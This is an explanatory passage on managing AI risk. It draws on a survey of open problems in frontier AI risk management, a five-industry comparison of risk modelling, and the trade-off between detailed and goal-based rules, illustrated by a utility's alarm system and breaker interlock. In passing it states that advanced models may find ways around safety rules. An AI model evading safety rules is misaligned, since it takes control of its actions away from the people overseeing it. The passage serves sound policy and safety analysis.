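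The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply more widely. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle covers failures nobody has listed, but it is hard to audit because it sets no test or threshold. US defence policy on AI changes quickly, so suppliers should check for later versions of both documents.

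Under both countries' rules, the organisation that wants the system also approves it, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from checking the decision. Assessors with security clearance who report to someone outside the project can reduce this conflict of interest.

### Open problems in managing frontier AI risk

Ziosi and colleagues searched the literature for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They classified each problem by whether researchers lack consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to apply what experts already agree on. They also named the people best placed to work on each problem, but deliberately proposed no solutions.

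This classification helps a standards committee judge when a new requirement would be useful. The committee can make an accepted method compulsory if organisations neglect it, but if researchers still disagree about the method, a detailed clause may lock in a poor one.

Misuse illustrates both situations. Ziosi and colleagues consider the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on prompts, connected tools and other software. A standards committee cannot resolve this by agreement. Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, even though taxonomies of harm and methods for considering hostile uses exist. A standard could require such a list now.

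The survey leaves out monitoring, reporting and communication to keep its scope manageable. This is a serious omission for unforeseen risks, because much of what Articles 72 and 73 require falls under these headings. Ziosi and colleagues also warn against treating a stage with few open problems as well developed, since researchers may understand it too poorly to describe what is wrong.

### Risk modelling in five industries

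Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries use risk modelling, by which they mean describing the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe the harm is. All five combine fixed tests, which a system passes or fails whatever the odds, with estimates of likelihood:

| Industry | Fixed tests or criteria | Estimates of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand named accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe | Models of thousands of accident sequences |
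| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | A matrix of probability and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws | Simulated financial losses |
| Finance | Banks must withstand a severe recession on paper | Limits on probable losses |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

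The nuclear industry learned that a fixed list of accidents is not enough. Its engineers had concentrated on a few severe events, but the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 came from a series of equipment failures and human errors. Models that trace many sequences of events were better suited to such accidents. A US study first applied these models systematically to reactors in 1975, and they became much more influential after Three Mile Island. Regulators kept tests against the fixed list as a minimum.

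The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, takes nearly the opposite view. It certifies a boat only on evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or testing, which excludes probability estimates. Separate groups are responsible for the design, the materials, and the building and testing, so each can check the others. The grid company could adopt the evidence rule for its interlock but not for the alarm ranking, where the most important question is how often a rare failure will occur.

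Banking shows that the choice of risk measure can hide the worst cases. A common measure, value at risk, is the loss that a bank will not exceed with a given probability, say 95%. It does not reflect how large the losses are in the remaining 5%. Suppose two alarm systems each cause losses of at most 10,000 customer-hours in 95 years out of 100 (all figures are illustrative). In the other five years, system A loses 20,000 each year, while system B loses 20,000 in four and two million in the fifth. Both have a value at risk of 10,000, so a standard that capped only that measure would treat them alike. However, the average loss in the worst five years, known as conditional value at risk, is 20,000 for A and 416,000 for B.

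Touzet and colleagues also want AI regulation to combine both approaches. In one arrangement they suggest, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits policymakers had set in advance. For the gravest harms, they argue that the probability must be zero and that the law should require proof of this.

Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can prove this for today's advanced models. The models can do too many things for engineers to draw up a stable list of possible accidents, they may find ways around safety rules, and some catastrophes are impossible to test directly. The team therefore calls for more research into AI that engineers can verify is safe.

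None of the five industries achieves a zero probability of failure. A reactor that passes the coolant test, for example, can still fail in a way that was not on the list. For a system with limited powers, however, engineers can apply a fixed test to the equipment around the model. The grid company could require the breaker to stay open even if the reading is frozen, the schedule is out of date and the dispatcher confirms a bad recommendation. A conventional interlock passes this test whatever the model does. The argument for verifiable AI is much stronger for agents with wide powers, because no comparably simple barrier can contain them.

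The comparison shows what mature industries do, but not how much of their safety comes from risk modelling. They also had decades of accidents to learn from, and their technology changes more slowly than AI.

### Detailed rules and goal-based rules

A regulator could require an interlock on every breaker that might energise a line under repair. Or it could require that no line carry power while a crew is working on it, and let the company choose the method. An inspector can check an interlock in minutes, but only the second requirement covers power that enters the line from a customer's solar panels.

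Aviation standards moved towards setting goals between the late 1990s and the 2010s. According to Touzet and colleagues, the industry had recognised that complying with fixed design standards did not prevent accidents in which people, procedures and technology interacted badly. Manufacturers must now look for hazards themselves and manage the risks. Often they must reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators kept strict design rules, such as the one on engine failure at takeoff.

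When a standard sets goals, the quality of the company's argument matters much more. Suppose a safety case rests on 20 independent claims, all of which must be true, and the company is 99% sure of each. It can be only about 82% sure of the conclusion (0.99²⁰). To be 99% sure, it would need to be about 99.95% sure of every claim. A persuasive case can also hide failure scenarios that nobody examined, so Touzet and colleagues want safety cases to draw evidence from risk models but not replace them.

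A regulator also needs skilled staff to judge such arguments. Without such staff, a regulator using a goal-based rule may end up accepting whatever the company submits, and a detailed rule would protect the public better.

It seems best to use detailed rules where the hazard is severe and a reliable safeguard exists, and goals for everything else. The interlock should be compulsory, and the goal should be kept alongside it to cover the solar panels. A goal should also require the vendor to keep old transformers from being neglected in the alarm ranking, but leave the method open, because nobody yet knows which is best.

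### Can a standard require the search itself?

Critics often complain that standards address past risks, and there is good evidence for this. Most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models, and ISO normally reviews a published standard only every five years. The clause on shifted clocks would arrive years after line 22 and would not address the next unforeseen risk.

Defenders can reply that a standard can require companies to look for new risks without naming them, as Article 72 does. The committee could replace its clause with *the provider shall list every property of the inputs that stayed constant in the training data, and test the system with each one changed*. A vendor that followed this clause carefully would have found the clock problem before the near miss, and would also test for a change from kilovolts to volts.

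The reply is convincing but incomplete, because a vendor could easily fulfil a duty to search without searching thoroughly. It could list three properties, test them and pass the audit. The standard therefore needs some measure of how thorough the search was.

Two teams could work separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 constant properties, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's items. If it has also found half of all such properties, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are probably still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many of them reappear in a second catch.

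The estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Two teams from the same vendor will tend to miss the same things, which makes the overlap between their lists large and the number of missing items look small. The standard should therefore require at least one outside team, and require the vendor to keep both original lists so that an auditor can see whether one team copied from the other.

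A small utility may be unable to pay for two teams. Utilities that use the same product could share the cost, since most of the properties will be the same for all of them. The vendor also has a reason to keep the list short if every new entry means more tests and a later release. The utilities can reduce this conflict of interest by choosing and paying the outside team themselves.
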